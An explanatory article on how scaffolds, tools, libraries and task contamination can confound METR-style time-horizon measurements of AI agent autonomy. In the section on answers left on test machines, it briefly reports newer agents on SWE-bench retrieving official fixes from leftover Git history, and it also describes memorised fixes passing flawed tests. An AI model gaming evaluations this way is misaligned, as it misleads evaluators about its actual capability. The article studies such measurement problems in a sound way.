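# Tools and libraries as a confound in measuring the growth of AI agent autonomy

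## What is measured, and how tools can distort it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act in steps towards a goal, for example by running commands on a computer and reading the results. In 2019 the best language models could handle software tasks that take a person a couple of seconds. By late 2026 the best agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Researchers treat this growth in task length as a measure of growing autonomy, meaning how much an agent can get done without help. But they can only test a model's autonomy inside a set-up that includes particular tools and installed software, and these set-ups have changed since 2019 along with the models. Some of the measured growth may therefore come from better tools.

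Forecasts differ depending on whether growth comes from the model or its tools, because a model's improvements carry over to new kinds of work, while a tool helps only where someone has installed it. Where it is installed, the tool may also improve the performance of older models.

### One run of an agent

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a task from METR's collection that takes a person 56 minutes. The task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, with only a set of example files as a guide to the conversion rules.

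In a typical run at such a task, the scaffold, the software around the model (many authors say "harness"), sends the model a text containing the task and a list of tools, which are actions the model can request, such as running a command or submitting an answer. The model can only produce text, so it returns a written request, such as to run the command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command on the test machine, adds the file names to the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. The next request might be to print one of the example files. A few rounds later the model produces a script, the scaffold saves and runs it, and Python stops with an error. The scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the model's next request contains a corrected script. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the run hits a limit on time or on tokens, the word-sized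 chunks in which a model reads and writes. A scoring program then checks the work and records a pass or a fail.

Four layers contributed to that result. The innermost is the model, a fixed set of numbers (its weights) that turns one text into another. The second is the scaffold, which runs the loop, offers the tools and manages how much of the earlier text stays in the model's input once a run gets long. The third is the libraries, existing code that an agent can call instead of writing its own. Python includes a library that reads JSON, the data format in this task, so the script can load a file in one line instead of needing a handwritten parser. The last layer is the test environment, which consists of the machine, its files, its internet connection if it has one, the time limit and the scoring program.

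An affordance is anything in the outer layers that makes a task possible or easier. Engineers can change affordances without changing the model. If they delete the JSON library, the job becomes longer for the same model in the same scaffold. If they add a tool that compares the script's output with the examples and prints the lines that differ, the job becomes shorter.

Model and scaffold are not cleanly separate, because a model needs skill to use the tools the scaffold provides. Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. The agent had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of the GPT-4 failures but only 2 of the o1 failures. Kwa and colleagues count better tool use and better recovery from mistakes among the main drivers of the growth they measured. Those look like gains in the model, but they also depend on the scaffold,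 because a model that can learn from an error message scores no higher if the scaffold never returns the message.

### The time horizon

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. The calculation starts with people. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and each task's length is an average of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timing. Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 study, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

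P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the h and b that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1, and the formula gives one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, the predicted success rate for a given b depends only on the ratio of t to h. A task twice as long as the horizon has the same predicted success rate whether the horizon is ten minutes or ten hours.

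Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that take people 15 minutes, 30 that take an hour and 30 that take four hours, and an agent tries each task three times. It passes 72 of its 90 attempts at the shortest tasks (80%), 45 at the middle ones (50%) and 18 at the longest (20%). A curve with h = 60 minutes and b = 1 (using natural logarithms) goes exactly through all three points. With b = 1 the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), which gives 60/75, 60/120 and 60/300. The same curve predicts a 10% success rate on a nine-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons, so the invented agent's curve is at the steep end of the realistic range.

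METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the running results, explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of about the horizon's length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

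David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that one intuition for measuring tasks in human time is that it reflects the number of actions a task requires. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, to try to leave expertise out and get closer to measuring agency. Rein called this speculative, but it suggests how tools can affect the measurement, since a good tool or library replaces many actions with one.

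*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions another assumption, that equal ratios between time horizons are equal steps. It recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, estimating from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

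### The trend since 2019

For the first METR series, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models (the most capable of their day) on 170 tasks, from choosing the right file name in a few seconds to programming projects of many hours. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. They lay close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, which indicates exponential growth. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave 143 days, which hinted at faster growth.

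Within a year, the tasks were almost too short to measure the agents. The revised suite that METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of around 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. In May, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

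The current version is METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a longer and more open-ended set of tasks. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That pace multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, up from about 3.3 when it doubled every seven months.

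Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates and that few of the tasks call for judgment. Agents did much worse on those that do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful, though they placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steep trend therefore describes work that a program can check, and it may not hold for research judgment.

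Uncertainty in the human times affects the doubling time much less than it affects the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without treating those times as exactly known, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error shared by all models moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that changes over the years, or that affects long tasks differently from short ones, can alter the doubling time.

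### Tools as a confound

Tools could cause this kind of error by acting as a confound, which in statistics is something that affects the outcome and also varies with the supposed cause. Here the outcome is the time horizon, and the supposed cause of its growth is better models. If researchers also give newer models better tools during testing, both models and tools improve with release date, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which of the two produced the gain.

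Both conditions have to hold. Suppose that a set-up multiplies a model's horizon by some factor s. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(measured horizon) = log(horizon in a fixed reference set-up) + log s

If s is the same for every model, the line sits higher but the doubling time does not change. If s grows with each generation, the measured slope is the model's growth plus the growth of s, and the chart, which has one point per model, offers no way to separate them. The bias can also run the other way. A scaffold that suited the models of 2023 and hampers those of 2026 would make s shrink, and the chart would then understate how fast models improve. (A single factor s is itself a simplification, since a tool may help one model far more than another.)

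There is reason to suspect some drift in METR's series. It starts with GPT-2, which could only continue text. Rein did not recall exactly how the team scored it, but suggested that for a multiple-choice task one could compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, which would involve no loop or command line. The latest agents run code, read the errors and try again over many steps. But the original series kept the set-up fairly steady for its later models. Most of them ran in a single METR scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. METR now picks a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it where failures look spurious. ErnestScribbler's check cannot settle whether the series drifted, because it varied the treatment of the human times and not the scaffolds the agents ran in.

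An invented case illustrates how large the effect could be. In January, a developer releases a model and tests it on the 90 tasks from the earlier example, many of which involve tables inside PDF files. The test machine has no library for reading PDFs, so the agent uses much of its token budget writing a reader. The scaffold's only tool is a command line, and the model uses it to rewrite a whole file for every small correction. The results are the same as above, with 72, 45 and 18 passes out of 90, and the horizon is one hour.

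In August the developer releases the same model under a new version number. The test machine now has a PDF library, and the scaffold has a new tool for editing single lines. The passes rise to 80, 60 and 30. Nobody has timed the human professionals again, so the tasks keep their old lengths of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, and the curve fitted to the new results has h = 120 minutes. On a chart of horizon against release date, the second version appears seven months after the first and exactly twice as high, consistent with the March 2025 trend, even though the two versions have identical weights.

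## Deciding what to hold fixed

Whether tools confound a measurement depends on what the measurement is for. Someone estimating how fast models improve would be wrong to count the doubling in the PDF example, but a firm with a backlog of PDF tables would be right to count it, because the August version does get through more of them.

### Three questions about one trend

Researchers who track model progress want to measure what newer weights add, so they have to change only the model and hold fixed the tasks, the times humans take to complete them, the scaffold, the tools, the libraries, the machine and the token budget. Otherwise, tools that improve alongside the models confound the comparison. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, likewise favors consistent protocols across models. However, the result holds only for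 the scaffold the researchers picked, and another scaffold might suit other models better.

A risk assessor asks what the best available system can do. An agent that can break into a company's network is no less dangerous if a good tool supplied half of the skill. The assessor therefore lets the scaffold vary and looks for a strong one. METR (2024) gives two reasons for this in its evaluation guidelines. It is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve once many people use a model, and a developer might have altered a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the relevant abilities. METR's process aims to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. Evaluators have to hold that effort fixed, along with the tasks and the scoring. If they spend two weeks tuning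 a scaffold for a 2026 model but ran a 2024 model once with default settings, part of the growth they report comes from the tuning.

Economists need to know what agents do in deployment. They hold fixed the kinds of work they study and how they count results, and let models, tools, permissions and users' habits vary as they do in the market. Records of real use suit this question better than test suites, because a tool that would top a benchmark has little effect on deployed work if few firms have installed it.

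Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir et al., 2023) distinguishes three kinds of capabilities, which helps separate these questions. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities include those plus whatever it could do with affordances it can obtain from its current situation. For example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but it could find a calculator online if it can browse the web.

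A test with fixed tools measures contextual capabilities in one chosen context, but the economist wants to measure them across the many contexts of real work. The risk assessor must consider reachable capabilities, and absolute ones if the weights might leak, although no finite test can cover every hypothetical set of affordances. A researcher who fixes the list of installed libraries but leaves the internet connection open has not fixed the affordances, because a stronger model can fetch more of them. If the January test machine had been online, for example, the agent could have downloaded a PDF library by itself.

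The framework does not settle whether a scaffold is part of the AI system. Sharkey and colleagues treat scaffolding prompts as part of the system, but they also list scaffolding among the things that determine the system's affordances. People who study agents also disagree about this.

### Where the credit belongs

The case for crediting the model starts from the limits of scaffolds. Even the best scaffold of 2026 would not turn GPT-2 into a programmer. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system for improving scaffolds automatically, calls this limit a scaffolding ceiling, because once the scaffold offers the right tools and information, more edits cannot supply reasoning that the model lacks.

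In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models revise scaffolds based on earlier runs, then measured how well three of those models solved tasks with the revised versions. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the choice of reviser changed any one solver's score by at most 5.1 percentage points, while the strongest and weakest solvers started 36 points apart. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model that they tested separately, loaded the available skill files (written procedures for particular kinds of task) only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. But the revisers could edit only skill files, prompts and stored notes, not the tools or the rules for running them, so the study leaves out much of what engineers change when they improve a scaffold.

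Others hold that only the pair of model and scaffold has a performance at all. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that a model keeps no memory from one step to the next beyond what the scaffold puts in its input. For a task of fifty steps, then, "the model's score" without a scaffold has no meaning. People nevertheless read one benchmark number as a fact about the model when they compare models, as a fact about the field when they track progress, and as a fact about the agent when they decide what to deploy. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the reading about the agent is well defined. They would accept a comparison between models if the researchers lock one scaffold for all of them, or if they use a crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold. With B(M, H) as the score of model M in scaffold H, a crossed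 design allows this split:

Var(B) = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction

The interaction is the remaining part, which arises because a scaffold helps some models more than others. It can be large. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a scaffold that an automated system had built for one model lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points and raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5. A scaffold built for Gemma raised its success rate by 32.2 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that a scaffold can help one model and hurt another.

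Zhang and colleagues claim that scaffolds often matter at least as much as models, but they limit the claim to long tasks and to frontier models of comparable ability. The claim is therefore a strong objection to leaderboards, which rank models released within months of each other, but a much weaker objection to a trend from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, whose models differ enormously.

A third camp argues that no one can cleanly separate a model from its scaffold, because developers train models inside scaffolds. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small model on simple web-page tasks and then reversed the order of the fields in the page description. The contents, the possible actions and the best action at every point stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. They show that an agent's score (with a technical adjustment for how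 far training has moved the model) equals the scaffold's ceiling minus the model's mismatch. The ceiling is the best score any model could get in that scaffold, and the mismatch is how much this model loses by choosing differently from the best model. Training in a fixed scaffold changes only the mismatch, but a new scaffold can change both.

In one of their experiments, swapping the scaffold gave a badly misleading result. They added an action that makes two clicks at once, which raised the ceiling slightly but raised the trained model's mismatch about ten times as much, so the score fell. A researcher testing scaffolds on that model would have rejected the new scaffold. But after further training in it, the model beat a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old one.

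Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, tried to separate the two kinds of skill. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solved tasks from other scaffolds, which taught it the tasks, on "rehearsals" in the target scaffold, where the instructions already contained the solution and the model only had to carry it out, or on both. In the target scaffold, the model scored 8.5% after the solved tasks alone, 32.5% after the rehearsals alone and 58.8% after both. If the two gains had been additive, the combined score could not have exceeded 41%. At least 17.8 points therefore cannot be credited to either kind of training alone, and any division of those points between the two would be arbitrary.

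These models are small, and frontier models trained on many scaffolds may be less brittle. Lee and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, did not substantially harm performance in other scaffolds, whereas training a model to imitate examples from a single scaffold sometimes reduced that performance to nearly zero. The inseparability view is right that a model has no scaffold-independent level of ability to measure. Researchers can still fix one scaffold and compare models in it, but the comparison will partly measure how familiar each model is with that scaffold.

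### How much of a scaffold a model can absorb

Training also moves work from the scaffold into the model's weights. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) suggests that models may gradually learn planning, tool use, reflection and error recovery, which engineers first built into the scaffold. A 2026 model that plans its own work in a bare scaffold may therefore be doing what the scaffold had to do for a 2023 model. If a test holds the scaffold fixed, all of this is attributed to the model.

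Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, produced the effect deliberately. They built specialized scaffolds for spreadsheet work, app use and chemistry. A second agent used the scaffolds' guidance to correct a 9-billion-parameter model's replies during practice runs, and the team trained the model on the corrected runs. The original model averaged 23.3% with only a command line and 41.7% with the specialized scaffolds, while the trained model reached 44.3% without them. Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, had less consistent results when they trained models to take over progress tracking, workflow and answer checking. With tools alone, some trained versions came close to the starting model with full support, but more of the same training did not always help. Both teams left the tools themselves outside the model.

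If a widely believed conjecture holds, one class of models cannot absorb every scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski prove this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), showing that a model can sometimes carry out every step of a scaffold without being able to represent the whole computation.

Their example is route-finding. A graph has N points joined by one-way links, and the problem is to decide whether any route leads from point s to point t. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, calls the model to check whether a link leads from one of them to another point, and adds each new point to the list. It stops when it reaches t or runs out of new points, after at most N² calls. A graph of a thousand points could therefore take up to a million calls, each needing only a lookup in a table of links.

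Without the scaffold, the model has to give the answer from the whole table. Theorists can describe a transformer (the usual design of a language model) with a fixed number of layers as a circuit in TC⁰, a class of circuits with constant depth and moderate size. The model stays in this class even if it first writes a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because there are few enough possible chains for such a circuit to check them all in parallel. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. If a model of this kind solved it for every graph, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe that it does not.

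The proof is about answering correctly on every graph, however large, so a model could still do well on most graphs that come up in practice. But experiments gave similar results. Gai and colleagues arranged 85 calls to a 1.7-billion-parameter model in a tree, where some calls proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and others combined them. The scaffold reached 43.6%. The same model, trained to reproduce the whole process in one pass, leveled off near 36%, and only a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap. In other experiments, a simpler scaffold or a longer chain of thought narrowed or closed the gap.

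So a model can take over a scaffold's work if it is large enough or writes enough reasoning, and frontier models keep getting larger and writing more. The theorem does not apply to models that write very long chains of thought. But doing the scaffold's work through longer reasoning uses more tokens, which is a reason to fix the token budget when comparing models. A newer model that has taken over a scaffold's search may look worse under a tight limit and better under a loose one. Models will also still need some outside support. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that the parts of a scaffold that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary, but that any task longer than the model's input limit needs some scaffold. Training also cannot give a model a live internet connection.

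### Confound or mediator

Holding the scaffold fixed is the right remedy when tools are a confound, but it removes part of the effect being measured when they are a mediator, which is a step on the path from cause to effect. Suppose exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing weight. A study that compares only people of equal weight will miss that part of the benefit. Likewise, if a stronger model writes a better scaffold and the scaffold raises the score, holding the scaffold fixed leaves out part of what the stronger model achieved.

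*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) contains an example of each. In the study, strong "builder" models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights did not change. The tasks were questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Each builder saw 5% of the questions with their answers and could write any program around the weaker model. On the full set of 3,900 questions, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% alone and 76% across all the scaffolds, and reached 91% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold.

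Better builders wrote better scaffolds, with those by GPT-5.5 averaging 88% and those by Grok-0.1 averaging 56%. Scaffolds by Claude Opus 4.7 also improved with more reasoning, from 71% at its lowest setting to 86% at its highest. The scaffold is a mediator here because the builder's ability affects the score only through the scaffold. Giving every builder the same finished scaffold would have removed the differences in score between builders.

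When Qian and colleagues studied which coding platform gives the best scaffolds, the choice of builder model was a confound. Builders averaged 80% in Claude Code and 75% in the other two platforms, Cursor and Codex, but Claude Code hosted only Claude models, which were mostly strong builders. When they compared the same builder in Cursor and in its own developer's platform, the average difference was 1.3 points, well within chance. Holding the builder fixed was correct here because the platform was not what made the builder strong.

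In a trend over time, both things can happen at once. Let M be the quality of the model and S the quality of its scaffold, and suppose for simplicity that their effects add up:

log(horizon) = aM + bS, where S = cM + U

Here c is how much a better model improves the scaffold, and U is whatever people improve independently. Substituting gives (a + bc)M + bU. Holding the scaffold fixed measures only aM. Letting scaffolds improve measures the whole sum, including the confounder bU. Neither measures (a + bc)M, the full effect of better models. If horizons double three times a year with up-to-date scaffolds and twice with an old one, the models' full effect is somewhere between two and three doublings a year, depending on how much of the scaffold improvement came from better models.

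The evidence on c conflicts. Lin and colleagues found that the best and worst revisers' average gains from a scaffold revision differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and that a 9-billion-parameter model's revisions helped about as much as Claude Opus 4.6's. Qian's results differ, probably in large part because Qian's builders could write code that answered questions outright. In one run that scored 88%, the code answered practically all of them, leaving GPT-5.4-mini almost nothing to do. Software repair, one of Lin's tasks, is harder to reduce to rules and closer to what METR measures. Stronger models also have less to gain. The same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26 points on average, but raised Gemini-3.5-flash's score, which started at 76%, by only 11.

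Scaffolds also affect how models are trained. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes a loop in which a better scaffold produces cleaner records of completed work, developers train a stronger model on those records, and that model runs into new limits of the scaffold. Holding the scaffold fixed at test time cannot remove the benefit the model gained from earlier scaffolds during training.

A researcher who wants to measure the full effect of better models can copy one of Qian's control conditions, in which GPT-5.4-mini built a scaffold for itself and gained 17 to 22 points. Every model would start from the same bare scaffold and have the same budget for improving it. The table includes this variant under the researcher's question.

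| Question | Held fixed | May vary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model add? (researcher tracking model progress) | Tasks, human times, scaffold, tools, libraries, internet access, machine, token budget | The model; for its full effect, also a scaffold it builds itself from a common start and budget |
| What can the best available system do? (risk assessor) | Tasks, scoring, elicitation effort | Model, scaffold, tools, libraries |
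| What do agents do as deployed? (economist) | Kinds of work, way of counting results | Model, scaffold, tools, permissions, users' habits |

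## Checking where the tasks come from

Even when every model gets the same tasks, the tasks may help some models more than others. The answer to a task may be on the public web, where it can end up in a later model's training data. The finished program may sit in a hidden folder on the test machine, where only a skilled agent will look. If later models memorize or find these solutions more often, their scores rise and the doubling time shortens, even though the tasks and the scaffold are the same. How exposed a suite is depends mostly on how its authors made it.

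### Written for the test, or cut from public code

The 170 tasks in METR's 2025 suite came from three collections written for testing. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. METR bought some of them from outside authors. METR's *Bounty*, a call for tasks that was open by early 2024, offered three times the cost of having a person do the task, plus a bonus for meeting criteria such as having a solution that models were unlikely to have memorized. The agent gets a command line, written instructions, and starter files such as code, data and documentation. A program scores the result between 0 and 1, and METR counts a score above a set threshold as a pass.

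METR wrote the other two collections. RE-Bench, published in 2024, has seven machine learning research problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. People had eight hours for each, and an agent passes if it reaches the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours. The 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) are single questions that take seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR added them for the 2025 paper because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed all the longer tasks.

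SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) in 12 open-source Python projects, rather than from problems written for a benchmark. Each issue is paired with the code change that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It does not see the tests used to score its fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

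In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company did this because it used such tasks in its risk assessments to judge how autonomous its models were becoming. Taking tasks from public code yields hundreds of realistic problems with little effort, but their answers have been on the web for years.

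### Public solutions and training cutoffs

HCAST labels each task by how private it is. A task is "fully private" if only METR has seen it. The other labels cover tasks whose problem is public, tasks whose solution is public too, and tasks whose public solution looks especially easy to memorize. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reports that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could trace 35 of the 46 task families in METR's 2025 subset, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public problems. Witkin concludes that models may have memorized so many answers that the trend can't be interpreted.

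*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* tests that worry by refitting METR's trend on only the fully private tasks. The refit at first put month-long horizons in 2039, about a decade later than METR's forecast. METR's researchers replied that it had also dropped SWAA, which METR had never published. Without SWAA, models from before 2023 have no measurable horizon, and the trend is fitted to two years of data instead of six. With SWAA restored, the contributor's date was only half a year later than with the full suite, or two years later in a fit to models since GPT-4o. One of the METR paper's authors got a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with seven in the paper.

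That is weak evidence against memorization as the main source of the growth. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were left before SWAA was restored, and the same author calculated that a sample this small widens the error bars by a factor of 2.3. The labels also depend on what METR knew, and an outside author could have reused an idea elsewhere without telling anyone.

A public solution cannot help a model whose training data ends before the solution appeared. The contributor's own task dates from April 2024, so models before GPT-4o could not have trained on it, but every later model might have. Exposure can therefore grow with release date, which makes it a confound and not just a source of error.

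OpenAI documented this kind of exposure in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that the parameter was probably introduced around Django 4.1.

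OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 knew the answers and had 15 turns to get details from them, and a judge model graded how much of each reply was specific to the task and new. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini needed only a task's ID to return the fix with its exact line numbers. The test shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the test doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

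*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) tested whether models could name the files a fix had changed when given so little context that they should not have been able to. The models were six times better at this on SWE-bench Verified than on the comparison benchmarks. But naming the right file is only the first step in a repair, and a model may know a famous project well without having seen the particular fix.

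Faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from having seen a task's original fix. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were missing from the issue description. In another 18.8%, they checked for extra features that the description left out. One task of the first kind, from the code checker Pylint, fails any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, even if the solution works. A model that has seen the original fix can use that name and pass.

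About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that had never seen any of the fixes might score no higher than about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months. Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low, which is compatible with OpenAI's count because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed".

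Contamination might also explain part of an odd result in METR's 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues computed time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores and got a doubling time of about 70 days, half of what their own suite gave for 2024 models. They suspect the cause is the benchmark's estimates of human time, which were too low for its easiest tasks. Memorized fixes would also shorten the doubling time, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. METR's suite did better in a small check on new work, in which three agents attempted five recent issues from METR's private code. Their success was consistent with METR's curves as long as the human times came from outside contractors.

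### Answers left on the test machine

Programmers keep a project's history in Git, which stores every saved version, or commit, in a hidden folder. To set up a task, SWE-bench's software returns the project to the commit before the fix and is supposed to delete all later commits. In 2025 it emerged that some had survived, so an agent could find the official fix with an ordinary Git command. The SWE-bench team called this a bug and patched it. Team members said it had gone unnoticed partly because it seemed to affect only more recent models, perhaps because training had taught them to look for shortcuts. The leak had been there all along but seems to have raised only the newer models' scores.

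Cursor, which makes the coding platform of that name, tried to measure how much such leaks raise scores. It reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, two related benchmarks, after replacing each project's history with a single commit and blocking network access except to approved package registries. It compared the results with those from the standard set-up and describes the gap as growing. The gap is an upper limit on how much the leaks raise scores, because programmers also consult a project's history and online documentation for legitimate reasons. Cursor also runs a competing benchmark built from private code, which gives it an interest in the result.

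The solution can also leak through the issue text. When GPT-4 in the SWE-agent scaffold led the SWE-bench leaderboard, about a third of its successful fixes were for issues whose report or comments already contained the solution. Any model may benefit from a hint in plain view, so this kind of leak probably distorts the trend less than a hidden commit does.

### Tests, reference programs and trial runs

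Some tasks let agents check their own work. In an eight-hour HCAST task, the agent has to speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies without changing what the program does. The agent can run the original program and compare outputs after each change. A person can do the same, and the help is legitimate, but it helps an agent that reacts to errors more than one that repeats them, as GPT-4 did far more often than o1. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents still struggled without clear feedback. A suite full of tasks with reference programs would therefore show faster growth than one without them, and the extra growth would not carry over to work that lacks a reference.

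A fix can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project to accept. METR (2026) paid maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review SWE-bench Verified fixes by five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, mixed in with the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that had passed the tests.

Task authors can also tune a task to a scaffold unintentionally. Suppose a task fails because the scaffold cannot handle a program that waits for keyboard input. If the author rewrites the task to avoid such programs, the suite then suits that scaffold and others like it. METR told its contributors to avoid tasks that need a specialized scaffold or are highly sensitive to the set-up. A stricter precaution was to write all the SWAA questions before running any model on them. Five of the 71 questions were later dropped because more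 than one person had answered them wrongly, so the selection depended on human results. To keep its own tuning separate from the main tasks, METR now adjusts the scaffold on a small development set first, according to its page of running results.

### What gets into a suite

METR's call for tasks asked for ones whose difficulty would not change if someone later posted a solution or released a library that did the job in a single function call. METR also preferred tasks that do not need the live internet, and suggested providing local copies of documentation. Both requests help keep the tools and information available to agents constant over the years.

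Other requests in the same document favor agents. Tasks should suit the strengths of language models, which in practice means writing code, using the command line or working with text, and scoring should ideally be automatic. An agent with a command line has the tool it needs for nearly every task in such a suite, whereas much office work requires talking to colleagues or judging when a result is good enough. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involve no other agents, rarely penalize a single mistake and take place in environments that only the agent changes.

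The 2025 study scored its longer tasks on 16 such factors, together called messiness, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin notes that no model in the study passed more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. But agents improved at a similar rate on both halves, so for models up to early 2025, choosing clean tasks seems to have raised the trend line without making it steeper.

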